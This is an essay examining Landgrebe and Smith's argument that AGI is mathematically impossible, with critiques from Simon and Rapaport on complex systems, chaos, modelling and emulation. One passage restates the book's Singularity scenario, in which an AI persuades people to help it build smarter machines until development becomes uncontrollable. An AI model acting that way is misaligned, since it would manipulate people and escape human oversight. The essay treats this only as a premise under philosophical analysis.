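# The complex-systems argument of Why Machines Will Never Rule the World

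## The book and the ideas it builds on

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible for mathematical reasons. By AGI they mean an AI at least as intelligent as human beings, or one that copes with problems in the human world about as adequately as they do. They reason that human intelligence belongs to a complex system (the brain and central nervous system), that nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of such a system, and that a computer can run only mathematical models. They compare this impossibility to that of a perpetual motion machine. They also hold that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general cognitive performance of a crow.

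The book uses "complex" as a technical term for systems with properties such as evolving elements, a steady supply of energy, chaos and non-ergodic behaviour (roughly, the average over one history of the system does not match the average over all its possible histories). A large language model with hundreds of billions of parameters is complicated but not complex in this sense. The authors class it as a *logic system*, meaning a system whose behaviour can be predicted with explicit equations or rules, and they put every computer in that class, whatever program it runs.

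Landgrebe trained as a physician and biochemist. In an interview with Dormehl (2022), *Why AI will never rule the world*, he recalled taking up mathematics to interpret his own laboratory data and finding that the methods constantly failed to fit the biology. He later founded Cognotekt, a German company that supplies AI systems for work such as insurance claims and medical billing, and ran into what he saw as the same problem. When customers asked for chatbots, he told them that chatbots would not work. The interview appeared in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo who works on applied ontology, the design of shared systems of categories that let databases exchange information. His work in that field led to an international standard.

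### How the argument developed

Smith told Dormehl that the book grew out of a paper on why neural networks fail at modelling language. That paper, Landgrebe and Smith's *Making AI Meaningful Again* (2019), argued that networks trained on raw text lose the context that gives sentences their meaning. It proposed making up for some of this loss with formal ontologies, which are hand-built descriptions of the kinds of things there are and how they relate. By December of that year, Landgrebe and Smith had moved on to arguing that AGI is impossible. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) presented an early version of the book's argument, claiming that AGI requires mastery of human dialogue and that no machine can achieve it.

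In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021), Landgrebe and Smith set a much lower standard for machine intelligence than they had two years earlier. They adopted a definition from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to stay alive and reproduce. An ant can do this, but they argued that no engineered agent will, because natural environments are full of complex systems that nobody can model. Their example was a self-driving car that simultaneously meets a low-flying flock of birds and a child running after a ball.

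*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) shifted the argument's emphasis from the environment to the brain. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) calls the environment-based version an argument from coping and the brain-based version an argument from emulation. A machine that coped well with an unpredictable environment would be direct evidence against the argument from coping, whereas the argument from emulation also depends on whether an AGI has to copy a brain.

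The book makes a stronger claim of impossibility than the authors made in 2021. They said then that no one could engineer such an agent with existing mathematics, but allowed that new methods might come if mathematics and physics changed fundamentally. The book claims impossibility for a priori reasons, of the kind that rules out an algorithm for the halting problem (deciding, for every program, whether it will ever stop). Yet in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barrier would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. That is a weaker claim, because no such revolution would overturn the proof about the halting problem. The book itself makes both claims.

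Janna Hastings (2024), in *In Our Own Image*, dates the first edition to August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. The copyright page gives 2023, which is why citations differ. Hastings also edited a 2024 symposium on the book in the journal *Cosmos + Taxis*. Simon's contribution, *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), restates both arguments in numbered steps, in his own words. Landgrebe and Smith's web page for the book also lists papers by the computer scientist William Rapaport and by Ragnar Fjelland, who says in his title that computers will not acquire general intelligence but may still rule the world. Landgrebe and Smith closed the issue with a reply.

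Landgrebe and Smith's second edition came out in April 2025. It applies the argument to large language models, which had become household products since the first edition. The 2025 table of contents shows a new chapter on the status of physics, which they present as the basis for the chapters that follow. They argue that if physics has adequate models only for a small and mostly idealised part of nature, the lack of a model of the brain seems less likely to be temporary. They also added a discussion of practical intelligence (the know-how people use without putting it into words) and an argument against the idea that we live in a simulation.

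*Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026), the latest statement by Landgrebe and Smith, is a short paper that answers two objections. The first is that brains are physical and computers can simulate physical systems, so a computer can in principle do what a brain does. The second is that AI systems are scoring higher on standard tests. Landgrebe and Smith reject both, but they do not treat flaws in the tests as proof of their own thesis that no machine will ever achieve AGI, because such flaws show only that the tests are defective.

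### Dreyfus and materialism

Audiences often told Landgrebe and Smith that they were repeating Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher. His *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) attacked the AI of its day, which applied logical rules to symbols. Dreyfus drew on Martin Heidegger, who held that people deal with the world first through practical involvement and only later, if at all, through explicit statements. On this view, logical formulations are the end product of a small part of mental life, so a machine that has only the formulations has very little of what makes up mental life.

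Landgrebe and Smith think Dreyfus was right about symbolic AI, but they argue from the mathematics of complex systems. They intend their argument to hold for neural networks and any future software as well. Their claim is therefore broader than an attack on symbolic AI, and also easier to challenge, since mathematicians and physicists can check it. They still draw on philosophy close to Heidegger's. Their account of will, language and social life relies on Max Scheler, Adolf Reinach and other early phenomenologists, who set out to describe experience as people live it. Landgrebe and Smith use these writers to help explain what intelligence is, while the impossibility of reproducing it in a machine is supposed to follow from the mathematics. The second edition's material on practical intelligence does bring them back towards Dreyfus's own concerns.

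In the book, Landgrebe and Smith treat mental events as physical events in the brain that obey the same laws as everything else. The 2026 paper calls this position "nomological monism" and describes it as a version of strict materialism. Landgrebe told Dormehl that with a perfect understanding of every molecule in the brain we could probably replicate it on a computer, but that we cannot write down the equations. Insisting that the brain is a physical object therefore doesn't answer their argument, because the disagreement is about whether anyone can get the right model of it.

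### States, trajectories and chaos

A dynamical system is anything whose condition changes over time according to a rule. Its *state* is a list of numbers that, together with the rule, determines what happens next. A swinging pendulum needs only two numbers, its angle and its speed of swing. In the 2021 paper, Landgrebe and Smith call such quantities state variables and give the *phase space* one dimension for each of them. The pendulum's phase space is therefore a surface, and each point on it is one possible state. As the pendulum swings, its state traces a path on this surface, called a *trajectory*. The phase space for three planets under gravity has eighteen dimensions, because each planet needs three numbers for its position and three for its velocity.

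Much in the authors' argument depends on whether the list of variables stays the same. In a logic system it does. In a complex system, they say, new variables appear, as when a child learns to walk or to play tag, and a model that someone wrote for the old variables has no place for the new ones. There is a complication, which their own definition brings with it: the variables depend on how the modeller chooses to describe the system. If we describe the child as a collection of moving atoms, learning to play tag adds nothing to the *kinds* of variable we need. (It would be a hopeless description to work with, of course.)

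Deterministic chaos is a different obstacle, and it can arise even in a system with one variable and a known rule. One such rule repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). If one run starts at 0.3000 and another at 0.3001, they stay within 0.01 of each other for seven steps, but by the twelfth step the first is at about 0.55 and the second at about 0.15. The process involves no randomness. The runs separate because the rule roughly doubles a small difference at each step, on average, and twelve doublings turn a difference of 0.0001 into one of about 0.4.

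In general, a small error δ₀ in the starting state of a chaotic system grows on average as

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ · e^(λt),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast nearby trajectories separate. The *Lyapunov time* is 1/λ, the time in which the error grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. Suppose a forecast is useless once the error reaches some size Δ. Solving for the time gives the forecast's horizon:

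T ≈ (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀).

Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely shrinks δ₀ to a tenth and extends the horizon by ln 10 divided by λ, which is about 2.3 Lyapunov times. A thousandfold improvement adds about 6.9. Better instruments push back the limit slowly because each further 2.3 Lyapunov times requires another tenfold gain in precision. The formula holds only while the error is small, and λ is an average, so some stretches of a trajectory are easier to forecast than others.

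Chaos limits how well we can forecast one particular trajectory. We can still know the rule and run it on a computer to produce a trajectory of the same general kind, and both runs above are good examples of what the rule does. This matters for the book's thesis because a machine may not need to predict what a particular person would have done next in order to behave intelligently.

### What a computer computes

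In the 1930s Alan Turing formalised the idea of a mechanical procedure by describing an idealised machine. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of instructions. Each instruction specifies what the machine writes, which way it moves and which instruction it follows next, given the symbol it has just read. The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, holds that such a machine can compute any function that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute by following a mechanical procedure. An ordinary computer does the same work faster, within the limits of its memory.

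Landgrebe and Smith conclude that every AI program, including a trained neural network, is a set of Turing-computable models that turn inputs into outputs deterministically. There is little to dispute in this claim. A chatbot can give two answers to the same question, but the variety normally comes from a pseudo-random number generator, which is itself an algorithm.

In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), a reply to the philosopher Anders Søgaard, Landgrebe and Smith credit Turing with the point that a machine can emulate only what someone can model mathematically. They say a computer can therefore emulate the human mind and body only in part, as a forecast partly emulates the weather. This step in the argument is more contentious, because Turing's paper of the 1930s concerns which numbers and functions a procedure can compute. Every program is a piece of mathematics, but it need not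 model whatever originally produced the behaviour it imitates. A chess program, for example, need not contain a model of a grandmaster's brain.

### Models and training

An *explicit* model is a set of equations or rules that people write down. Newton's account of the Earth's orbit, for example, uses a few symbols whose meanings a physicist can state. An *implicit* model is a set of parameters that a computer finds by fitting them to data. Nobody chooses the individual values or can say what most of them stand for. GPT-3, the language model that Landgrebe and Smith cite in 2021, has about 175 billion parameters. In their view, neither kind of model can capture a complex system as a whole.

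The authors' usual illustration of training is a spam filter. The engineers collect a large number of emails, each paired with a record of whether its recipient filed it as spam. They choose a mathematical function with adjustable parameters, which takes the email as its input and gives out a verdict. At first the parameters are arbitrary and the verdicts worthless. A *loss function* ℓ assigns each verdict a penalty according to how far it is from what the recipient did, and the average penalty over all *n* examples,

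(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

is the quantity that training tries to reduce. Here *xᵢ* is an email, *yᵢ* the recipient's decision and *f* the function. The computer works out which small change in each parameter would lower the average, makes the changes, and repeats this very many times. Language models learn from text in much the same way: the input is a passage, the right answer is the word or word fragment that comes next, and no one has to label anything by hand.

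Engineers can train a spam filter on emails that people have sorted, without writing down *why* people regard an email as spam. The resulting model captures how people file their email but not how their brains do it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that this works, sometimes better than a typical human. In *Making AI Meaningful Again*, they say the examples must be digital, plentiful and consistent, so that similar inputs go with similar outputs. Email sorting can be learned because people do it in a repetitive way. They contrast this with the price of oil, which has no consistent relation to political and economic events. So even on their account, a model can be trained to reproduce some behaviour that comes from human brains.

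A trained model can go wrong when new data differ from its training data, a change engineers call *distribution shift*. In January 2019 the authors gave Google Translate a German sentence ordering a man named Mehl to run. *Mehl* is also the German word for flour, and the program translated the sentence as an order for flour to run. The word appeared in its training text many times as flour and too seldom as a bare surname. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* states that a trained model *will* compute undesired outputs when the data come from a different distribution. The 2026 paper more carefully states that good results in training and testing give no *guarantee* once the distribution has changed. That is correct, but it leaves open how well a given system will do on the new data, so one has to test it.

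## The argument step by step

In the foreword to their book, Landgrebe and Smith give the argument in seven lines and call this version somewhat simplified. In plainer words, it runs:

- A1. An AGI would need technology at least about as intelligent as people are. (This comes from their definition of AGI.)
- A2. The only way to engineer such technology is to write software that emulates the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and central nervous system.
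- B1. To emulate a system's behaviour in software, we need a mathematical model from which we can predict that behaviour.
- B2. No one can build such a model of a complex system.
- B3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- B4. So no one can emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
- C. So AGI is impossible.

B4 follows from the three lines above it and adds no assumption of its own. The rest forms a chain in which each item requires the next:

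AGI → intelligence comparable to ours → emulation of the neurocognitive system → predictive model of that system.

According to B2 and B3, nobody can have the last item, the model. Without the model there is no emulation, and without the emulation there is no technology of comparable intelligence, and so no AGI. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

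But the argument is valid only if "emulation" means the same thing throughout. A2 is about emulating a *system*, while B1 is about emulating the *behaviour* of a system. If emulation means copying the inner process, B1 is hard to deny, since we can hardly copy a process we cannot describe, but A2 becomes a strong claim, because it rules out every machine that gets the same results in some other way. If emulation only means matching the behaviour, A2 is much easier to accept and B1 becomes the strong claim. Accepting A2 in the behavioural sense and B1 in the copying sense does not establish C.

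The argument's success depends on A2, B1 and B2, because A1 and B3 are easier to accept. A machine could meet the book's definition of AGI just by coping with the world's problems as well as we do, so A1 holds only if coping that well counts as comparable intelligence, which seems a fair reading. B3 depends on what makes a system complex, and the book's definition makes B3 easy to satisfy.

The claim in the book's title depends on a further step about the "Singularity", which Landgrebe and Smith define as a point after which AI development becomes irreversible and uncontrollable. They argue that reaching this point would require an AI that could engineer a machine more intelligent than itself, that such an AI would at first have to persuade people to help it, and that only an AGI could do this. They conclude that if AGI is impossible, so is the Singularity. This argument does not cover harm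 from machines that fall short of AGI.

### Seven properties of complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith list seven properties of complex systems, which Simon (2023) summarises in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. One is *evolutionary character*, meaning that a system's boundary can move, elements can enter and leave it, and the kinds of element and interaction can change. Landgrebe and Smith (2021) give languages as one example. Speakers coin words, drop others and change the meanings of those that remain, so any complete list of a language's elements goes out of date.

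In Newton's physics, a planet and a cannonball obey the same law of attraction, and we need to know only their masses, positions and velocities. Complex systems have *element-dependent interactions*, which depend heavily on what kind of thing each element is. Simon gives the example of phosphorylation, a reaction that cells use to switch proteins on and off. An enzyme called a kinase takes a phosphate group from ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, and attaches it to a protein. The kinase, the ATP and the protein each have a different role in the reaction, which nobody could work out from their masses and speeds alone. An element's role can also change over time.

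*Force overlay* means that the basic forces of physics (gravity, electromagnetism, and the strong and weak nuclear forces) act together in the system. Astronomers need little besides gravity to calculate a planet's orbit. In a human body, gravity pulls blood towards the feet, and electromagnetic forces hold molecules together and carry nerve signals. The strong force holds each atomic nucleus together, and the weak force makes a few of the body's potassium atoms decay. Force overlay may matter less than the other properties, since a model of a nerve cell can usually treat atomic nuclei as fixed lumps of mass and charge.

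In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith illustrate *non-ergodicity* with a gamble borrowed from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins and loses equally often has a growth factor of √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 a round, a loss of about 5%. If everyone starts with 100 euros, then after 100 rounds the average over all possible players is about 13,000 euros, because a few players win enormous sums, while the median player has about 50 cents. In contrast, an undisturbed bottle of water in equilibrium is ergodic. Over a long enough time, any one molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so following one molecule would give the same averages as taking a snapshot of all of them. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble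 is a simple case and that we cannot generalise from it to real complex systems.

A cup of coffee cools to room temperature and stays there. A *driven* system has a reliable source of energy that keeps it from settling into such an equilibrium. People stay at about 37 °C for decades because they keep eating.

The boundary between a *context-dependent* system and its surroundings keeps changing, and the system may follow different principles in different settings. In 2021, Landgrebe and Smith gave the example of a housefly, which cannot adapt to a window pane and behaves erratically when caught behind one. By contrast, they said the solar system would behave the same way if it were some light weeks closer to Alpha Centauri.

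The last property is *deterministic chaos*, and the standard example is the weather. Simon doubts that the brain clearly has this property. Researchers still debate how chaotic a healthy brain is, and whether it instead works at or near *criticality*, a borderline between order and disorder.

In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith stated that having just one of the seven properties makes a system complex. Simon reserves the term "fully complex" for systems that have them all. The choice of definition affects which premise is harder to defend. If one property is enough, B3 holds because the brain is certainly driven, even if neuroscientists decide it is not chaotic. But then B2 has to hold for everything with even one of the properties, including Peters's gamble and the chaotic rule that replaces *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*), both of which have exact models that fit on one line. Landgrebe and Smith could answer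 that these are pieces of mathematics and not natural systems, but they would then have to say what else about natural systems makes them impossible to model. If a system needs all seven properties, B2 no longer covers such cases and is more believable, but B3 then requires the brain to have all seven.

### Logic systems

Landgrebe and Smith wrote in 2024 that a logic system has none of the seven properties. In 2021, they had described logic systems as those that people model, design and build with "extended Newtonian mathematics", which for them includes standard logic. Such a system has a fixed phase space, is ergodic with respect to its main function, and works in much the same way wherever it is. For example, a car runs on any terrain it was designed for, as long as there is gravity and oxygen for the engine and the slope is not too steep.

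Whether something counts as a logic system depends on how we describe it. Landgrebe and Smith call a steam engine a logic system when we consider only how it does its main job, and a complex system when we include the energy it dissipates in its boiler. Phones and laptops also dissipate energy, but this is mostly irrelevant to what they are for. The steam engine is plainly driven, so by the 2024 rule it ought to be complex, and it counts as a logic system only because the description leaves out the boiler. Landgrebe and Smith think no description of the brain can similarly leave out the unmanageable parts and keep what matters for intelligence, because they hold that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to be working. As evidence they cite neurological disease and intoxication, in which a partial malfunction is enough to impair the brain.

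Some engineers build things by trial and error, without a mathematical model. In 2021, Landgrebe and Smith replied that if such a device does its job, somebody has or could build a model of it that is about as accurate as the measurements. Three years later, they said instead that engineers must have a way to test a machine, but that the test need not be mathematical. They gave braking by friction as an example of something with no mathematical model.

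Simon sees no clear reason why digital systems could not have the seven properties. He mentions the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule and can produce patterns that move and collide. He also mentions neural networks during training, when their parameters keep changing and often get stuck in one region of the possible values. In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith answered that a program's output can resemble that of a complex system in some respects without the program being complex. They are right about the program, but this does not settle the argument, because an AGI would not need to be a complex system if engineers could make the resemblance close enough.

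### Adequate and synoptic models

In B2, Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone can have a model of a complex system that is both *adequate and synoptic*. A synoptic model covers the system as a whole, and an adequate one predicts it accurately enough for the purpose. B2 still allows for partial models, and scientists have plenty of those. Landgrebe and Smith mention breathing, heartbeats and the sleep-wake cycle as patterns that people can model, and in 2026 they also count large language models as partial models, since these produce mostly correct syntax. Blood pressure is an example of where partial models fall short. According to the 2021 paper, physiologists can describe roughly how it works, but they do not understand essential hypertension (high blood pressure with no identifiable cause) and cannot treat its underlying cause.

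Landgrebe and Smith count a model as accurate enough, or "adequate and synoptic", if it would let us engineer AI systems that meet the requirements for emulating intelligence. On that reading, B2 amounts to the claim that nobody can build the kind of model that would make AGI possible, which is very close to the argument's conclusion. B2 therefore needs support that does not mention AGI. They try to supply it in chapters 7 and 8, where they go through the available mathematical methods and argue that each one fails.

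It is also unclear what the model has to predict. Simon notes that a meteorologist might want a hurricane model either to predict when and where a particular hurricane will reach land or to simulate hurricanes with the general profile of real ones. Models can produce such simulations even when they cannot precisely predict a real storm's landfall. A digital copy of a particular person might require the precise kind of model, but Simon argues that an AGI needs only the general kind, because it does not have to be a copy of anyone. He grants that nobody has yet shown that such a model can be built for human-level intelligence.

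### What "impossible" means

Landgrebe and Smith call something *technically* impossible if it can't be done with today's technology. Their example is controlled nuclear fusion that yields more energy than it takes in. Something is *physically* impossible if it would break a law of physics. Here they cite the scallop theorem, but they state it too broadly, saying that nothing can swim forward in a very viscous fluid. The theorem covers only swimmers whose stroke looks the same in reverse, like a scallop opening and closing its shell. Bacteria can swim in such fluids by rotating a corkscrew-shaped tail.

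A problem is *mathematically* impossible if it has no solution for a priori reasons, whatever the quality of the data, the hardware or the ability of the people working on it. The book mainly uses "impossible" in this sense. Its examples include the halting problem and the *n*-body problem, which is to find a formula for the motions of several bodies that attract one another by gravity. The second example can also be used against the argument, because astronomers can still compute the motions step by step without a formula. Simon mentions NASA's DART and OSIRIS-REx missions, which both sent spacecraft to asteroids, as signs that people can often find a good enough approximation.

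In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argue instead that we cannot *obtain* the equations, as Landgrebe had told Dormehl, or the parameters and starting conditions. To simulate one brain exactly, they say, we would have to specify the initial quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They also do not think the human mind can create mathematics that captures a complex system as a whole. These are limits on measurement and on human brains, and the book expressly excludes such limits from its definition of mathematical impossibility. They could be permanent, but nobody has proved that they are.

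The comparison with perpetual motion has a similar weakness. Landgrebe and Smith imagine a critic who says that new mathematics might one day allow a model of the mind, just as new physics might allow a perpetual motion machine. They answer that nobody has proposed such mathematics. They add that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who both tried to model complex systems, concluded that such an advance would never come. They also recall that Andrey Kolmogorov's 1941 papers raised hopes of understanding turbulence mathematically, and that these hopes faded.

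Physicists, however, rule out perpetual motion because the laws of thermodynamics apply to machines of every design and have survived a great many tests. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable law about models. The judgement of Feynman and Heisenberg is good evidence that the problem is extremely hard, but it is a forecast about what later mathematicians will find.

Smith applied the comparison to trained systems at a seminar at USI, a Swiss university. According to USI's *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence*, he said that training data must vary about as much as the data the system will receive in use, and that nobody can assemble such data for the human mind or language.

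### What machines can do

Landgrebe and Smith call themselves fervent optimists about AI for specific tasks. Their book describes AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat expert Go players, as a stunning achievement. They say it succeeded because Go has complete rules and a low-dimensional phase space. Engineers supplied suitable examples, and the program then played against itself and found strategies that were not in those examples. It could not have found such a well-defined problem on its own. In 2021, Landgrebe and Smith gave a related explanation for missile defence, saying that it works because incoming missiles follow Newton's laws.

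Landgrebe and Smith also count translation and image recognition among the successes of AI. In 2026, they add that language models are "very effective and efficient" in software engineering if people carefully review the output, but they blame unreviewed code for high maintenance costs and outages. This is a bigger concession than the one about games, because writing software is a much less confined task than playing Go.

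### Evidence for and against the premises

A2 is the claim that only an emulation of the human neurocognitive system would suffice for AGI. It could fail on conceptual grounds if an AGI has to do certain things but does not have to do them the way a brain does. A machine that did not imitate a brain could also refute it by coping with the human world about as well as people do. A2 is harder to confirm because it covers every other possible route to AGI. Landgrebe and Smith consider and reject several alternatives in the book, and repeated failures of other designs would make A2 more likely, but somebody could always propose a new design.

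Experiments bear most directly on B1, the claim that emulation needs a predictive mathematical model. Researchers can train a program on the recorded behaviour of a complex system, without giving it the underlying equations, and test it on new data. If it does well, people can emulate behaviour without first having a model of the process that produces it. Landgrebe and Smith could still say that the trained program is itself a mathematical model, and only a partial one, so the experiments also have to show how much of the behaviour it captures. B1 would gain support if such programs kept failing as soon as conditions changed.

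Establishing B2 in the book's main sense of "impossible" would require proving a theorem about complex systems in general. Failed attempts to model the brain or the economy support the weaker claim that nobody currently knows how to model them. A single model that covered a fully complex system and predicted it well enough would refute B2, provided both sides had agreed on what counted as "well enough" before seeing the results.

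Tests of AI systems bear on the argument's conclusion, and so on all its premises together. In 2026, Landgrebe and Smith proposed tests made from non-ergodic data that developers hold back from training, renew continuously and cannot optimise for, and they predicted that machines would fail them. If a machine did about as well as people across the whole range of human problems, at least one premise would be false, though we could not tell which. If it failed, all the premises might be true, or the machine might not be good enough yet.

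## Whether general intelligence requires emulating a brain

According to premise A2, the only way to engineer technology as intelligent as people is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. How plausible this is depends on how closely a machine has to resemble a person. Suppose a hospital wants a machine to do the work of Anna, one of its pharmacists. Its engineers could aim for any of these:

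- *A copy of Anna's brain.* The machine would do on any given day what Anna herself would have done.
- *A new member of the same type.* This would be like hiring another pharmacist, who would decide some cases differently.
- *The same procedure.* The machine would go through Anna's steps, checking the dose first, say, and then the patient's other drugs.
- *The same inputs and outputs.* It would give Anna's answer to every prescription, whatever steps it took to get there.
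- *The same tasks done about as well.* It would make no more harmful mistakes than pharmacists do, though it might make different ones.

A copy of Anna's brain clearly requires a detailed model of that brain. Matching her outputs may be nearly as demanding, since the machine would have to repeat her mistakes as well as her good decisions. Doing her job about as well as she does is the easiest of the five, and it is enough to meet the second half of Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI, which requires only coping. A2 therefore holds only if no machine could cope without emulating a brain.

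### Simulating and emulating

The computer scientist Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, treats an agent's behaviour as a function, a rule that gives an output for each input. One agent *simulates* another if it computes the same function by any method. It *emulates* the other if it also uses the same algorithm and perhaps even the same data structures. There are many degrees between the two.

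Two programs can put names in alphabetical order in different ways. One repeatedly picks the earliest name left, while the other splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. They produce the same output for every list, so each simulates the other, but on a strict reading neither emulates the other. A universal Turing machine, by contrast, emulates another machine because it reads that machine's instructions from its tape and carries them out. Rapaport admits that his terms are still vague and mentions sorting as a case that needs more discussion.

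Rapaport thinks most AI researchers want only simulation, and he reads Landgrebe and Smith as requiring something near the other end of the range. Their definitions do not clearly support this reading. They define an emulation as one entity's imitation of another's behaviour, and a simulation as following a process through time. By these definitions, an emulation might only have to match behaviour, so B1 is the premise that needs the most defence.

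A second ambiguity concerns what the machine has to emulate. A2 refers to the neurocognitive system, but in a note to the same premise Landgrebe and Smith promise to reject strategies that do not emulate "human intelligence". Rapaport objects that this treats the brain and intelligence as one thing, when AI research partly aims to find out whether something other than a brain can be intelligent. He also points out that the book's foreword describes AI as modelling the *functions* of the brain, which something other than a brain might perform.

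Landgrebe and Smith's evidence from disease and intoxication shows that a human brain has to be in good order to work properly, which doesn't settle whether general intelligence requires emulating one. Aeroplanes fly without feathers, even though a bird can't fly once its flight feathers are pulled out. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin making a similar point, that we can fly even though we still don't understand feathers.

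### Copies and new individuals

Philosophers call an individual thing a *token* and the kind it belongs to a *type*. In Simon's hurricane example, the forecast of one storm's landfall concerns a token, and the simulation of typical storms concerns the type. An AGI would need to emulate only a type, and Simon stresses that this type is "system with human-level intelligence", not "system as complex as a human". Rapaport argues similarly that there is no generic brain, so an exact emulation would have to copy a particular person's brain, whereas human intelligence covers a range and an AGI only has to fall within it.

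In his 2024 paper, Simon applies the distinction between types and tokens to a related claim, that brains are not computers. He reconstructs the argument in two steps: if nobody can model a brain adequately, nobody can emulate it faithfully enough, and if nobody can emulate it, it is not a computer. Simon argues that the first step fails for types, because engineers might produce another system of the same kind without an accurate model of any existing brain. He argues that the second fails for tokens, because being unable to copy one brain would not show that brains don't compute, just as being unable to reproduce the exact electrical state of a ten-year-old laptop does not show that it isn't a computer.

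Simon also considers a fallback argument for Landgrebe and Smith, that our complexity may be what makes us intelligent, so any machine of the same type would need the seven properties too. He does not find this obvious but thinks it deserves consideration. The argument would need evidence about *which* properties of the brain contribute to intelligence, not just the fact that the brain has all seven.

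In their 2024 reply to critics, Landgrebe and Smith mention having children as one way to create intelligence without mathematics. Parents can do this because biological processes form the child, so it doesn't assure us that engineers could do it with software. But it does show that people can produce an intelligent being without a model that can predict its behavior.

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith object that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment, since it would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system. This is true, but it is equally true of a living person. A simulated brain that behaved like a competent adult would cope about as well as people do, even if it could not forecast the stock market.

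### Whether a partial model is enough

Rapaport mainly argues that an AGI doesn't need a perfect model of anything. He relies on the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that every model ignores most of its subject, and that thinking must do the same because nobody could act on unlimited detail. Rapaport borrows the physicist Frank Wilczek's example of a balloonist, who has no use for the position of every atom of gas in the balloon. He also cites Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to one's environment with insufficient knowledge and resources.

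Rapaport applies the point to self-driving cars. Landgrebe and Smith say in the book that such cars need the kind of reliability a mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers are not that reliable. Rapaport would compare the total number of serious accidents the cars and human drivers have, and would accept that the cars might have some accidents of kinds that people never have. He responds similarly to the complaint that a machine in conversation may miss a pun or answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question. Plenty of people miss puns, and people under pressure sometimes respond to cries for help in the same way.

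This shows that a model can leave things out and still be good enough. Rapaport leaves open how much it can omit before a machine falls below the human standard. Philosophical analysis can't answer that question, because the answer depends on the task and the machine.

In their 2024 reply, Landgrebe and Smith deny that perfection plays any part in their argument, and they count 33 uses of the word and its relatives in Rapaport's essay. They claim instead that human mathematics cannot model any complex system, including whatever enables a foraging parrot to master a new situation without trial and error. They say we have no idea how to emulate this "at any level of exactness".

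The book's definition of an adequate model, as Simon quotes it, allows the model to be approximate, so Rapaport is wrong to say that "adequate" means "perfect" for Landgrebe and Smith. But he quotes passages in which they ask for near-perfection. In one, they say that inexact predictions are insufficient for an AGI meant to replace people at complex tasks in natural environments. In another, they say that to explain or predict how the mind depends on the body, we would have to understand every cell component that contributes to consciousness, and do so in individual people.

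These passages are hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI. An adequate model has to meet its requirements, and the requirement here is to cope about as well as people, who manage complex tasks every day with inexact predictions. The phrase "at any level of exactness" is also stronger than their 2023 comparison of partial emulations to weather forecasts, which people find useful despite their errors. If their argument doesn't depend on perfection, they have to show that every partial emulation will always cope worse than people do, which is much harder than showing that no emulation will be exact.

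Rapaport also asks what turbulence has to do with cognition. Landgrebe and Smith answer that blood flows turbulently in the vessels that supply the neurons, and that the brain's electric currents have turbulent features too. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could copy a brain in full detail, but it has no obvious bearing on a machine that doesn't emulate a brain.

### Intelligence as a response to novelty

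Landgrebe and Smith reject other routes to AGI partly because of their account of intelligence. They regard Max Scheler's definition as the best available. According to Scheler, a living organism behaves intelligently when it responds meaningfully and appropriately to a new situation, one that is typical neither of its species nor of its own life. The response must be sudden, without trial and error, and independent of earlier attempts at the problem. In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith described intelligence more briefly as responding adequately to a situation "without any preparation".

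Landgrebe and Smith distinguish two kinds of intelligence, which Simon traces to two psychologists. *Primal* intelligence is William Stern's ability to adapt to new situations, and all animals have it. *Objectifying* intelligence, which Landgrebe and Smith think only humans have, covers what Linda Gottfredson listed under general mental ability, such as planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. Neither description mentions how a brain works. Scheler refers to a living organism, but if that alone excluded machines, Landgrebe and Smith would not need mathematics to reach their conclusion.

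Novelty is hard to define for a machine. Landgrebe and Smith grant that AlphaGo plays Go better than people do, but they deny that it is more intelligent because, they say, it cannot solve problems it has not encountered before. Yet Go programs regularly face positions that no one has ever played. "Novel" must therefore mean a new *kind* of problem, and someone has to decide what separates one kind from another. It is especially hard to decide which kinds are new to a language model, because its training text describes an enormous range of situations.

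Trial and error raises a similar difficulty. Landgrebe and Smith attribute intelligence to billions of years of evolution, including many failures, but Scheler's definition does not disqualify a parrot because its ancestors failed. If training is the machine's counterpart to evolution, a trained program could respond intelligently to a problem unlike anything in its data. If training is more like an individual's own earlier attempts, the same objection applies to people, since schooling prepares them for much of what they do. Either way, Scheler's definition calls for a test on unfamiliar problems and does not specify the internal makeup of whatever solves them.

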